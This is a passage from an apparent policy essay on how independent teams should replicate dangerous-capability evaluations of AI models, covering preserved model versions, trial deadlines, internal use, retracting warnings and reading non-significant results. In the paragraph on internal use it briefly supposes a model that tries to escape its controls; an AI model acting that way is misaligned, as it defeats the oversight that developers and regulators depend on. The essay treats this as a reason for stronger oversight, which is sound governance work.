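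A team that the developer does not control should therefore run a larger trial with new participants and a new task of similar difficulty. If the original task resembled something in the model's training data, reusing it would repeat the mistake. OpenAI changed the problems when it retested Astra, but it ran the retest itself. It also evaluated its own results when it reran GAO's requests, and IBTimes UK notes that no independent party had verified the result.

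The outside team also needs the version of the model that produced the first result. Developers replace models within months, so a company could respond to an earlier finding by saying that the product has changed. Even if true, that would not show whether the original warning was right. A duty to keep the tested version and its settings would let the team repeat the test fairly, and a second test on the newer version would show whether the danger had grown or gone away.

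The deadline depends on the kind of test. Testers can repeat a cyber test in days or weeks, but repeating a trial with nearly 300 novices could take many months. Government scientists could check sooner whether the participants' work would have succeeded as a real step towards a weapon. The full trial should finish before the developer releases the model without strong safeguards. If the government runs the trial and misses the deadline, the developer should not automatically be allowed to release the model, as it would be under OpenAI's plan. But an understaffed agency should not be able to block a model indefinitely, so officials who need more time could be required to publish a reason and a new date.

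Whether internal use should continue depends on who could cause the harm. In the invented trial, the danger comes from novices with access to the model. The developer could let a small group of staff keep using the model, tighten its defences against theft and refuse outside access until the follow-up is complete. If the preliminary result were instead that the model tried to escape its controls, ordinary internal use would itself be dangerous, and the developer should pause it, apart from carefully isolated tests, until it understood what had happened. In both cases, further training could strengthen the ability while the outside team was still studying an older version.

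When officials withdraw a concern, they should tell everyone who received the warning. If the warning was public, the correction should be equally prominent. The eventual reassurance about rosiglitazone was less prominent than the warning. Officials should also explain why they withdrew the concern, since finding a programming error in the first trial is different from finding little effect in a larger one.

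The announcement of the second result should not call the model safe merely because that result was not statistically significant. Suppose 34 of 138 novices succeed with the model and 29 of 138 succeed without it. The difference is about 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 points lower to 14 points higher. The announcement could say that the large effect in the first trial has not reappeared and that any real increase is unlikely to exceed 14 points. The developer and the government should state in writing, before the second trial begins, whether an increase of 14 points would be tolerable.
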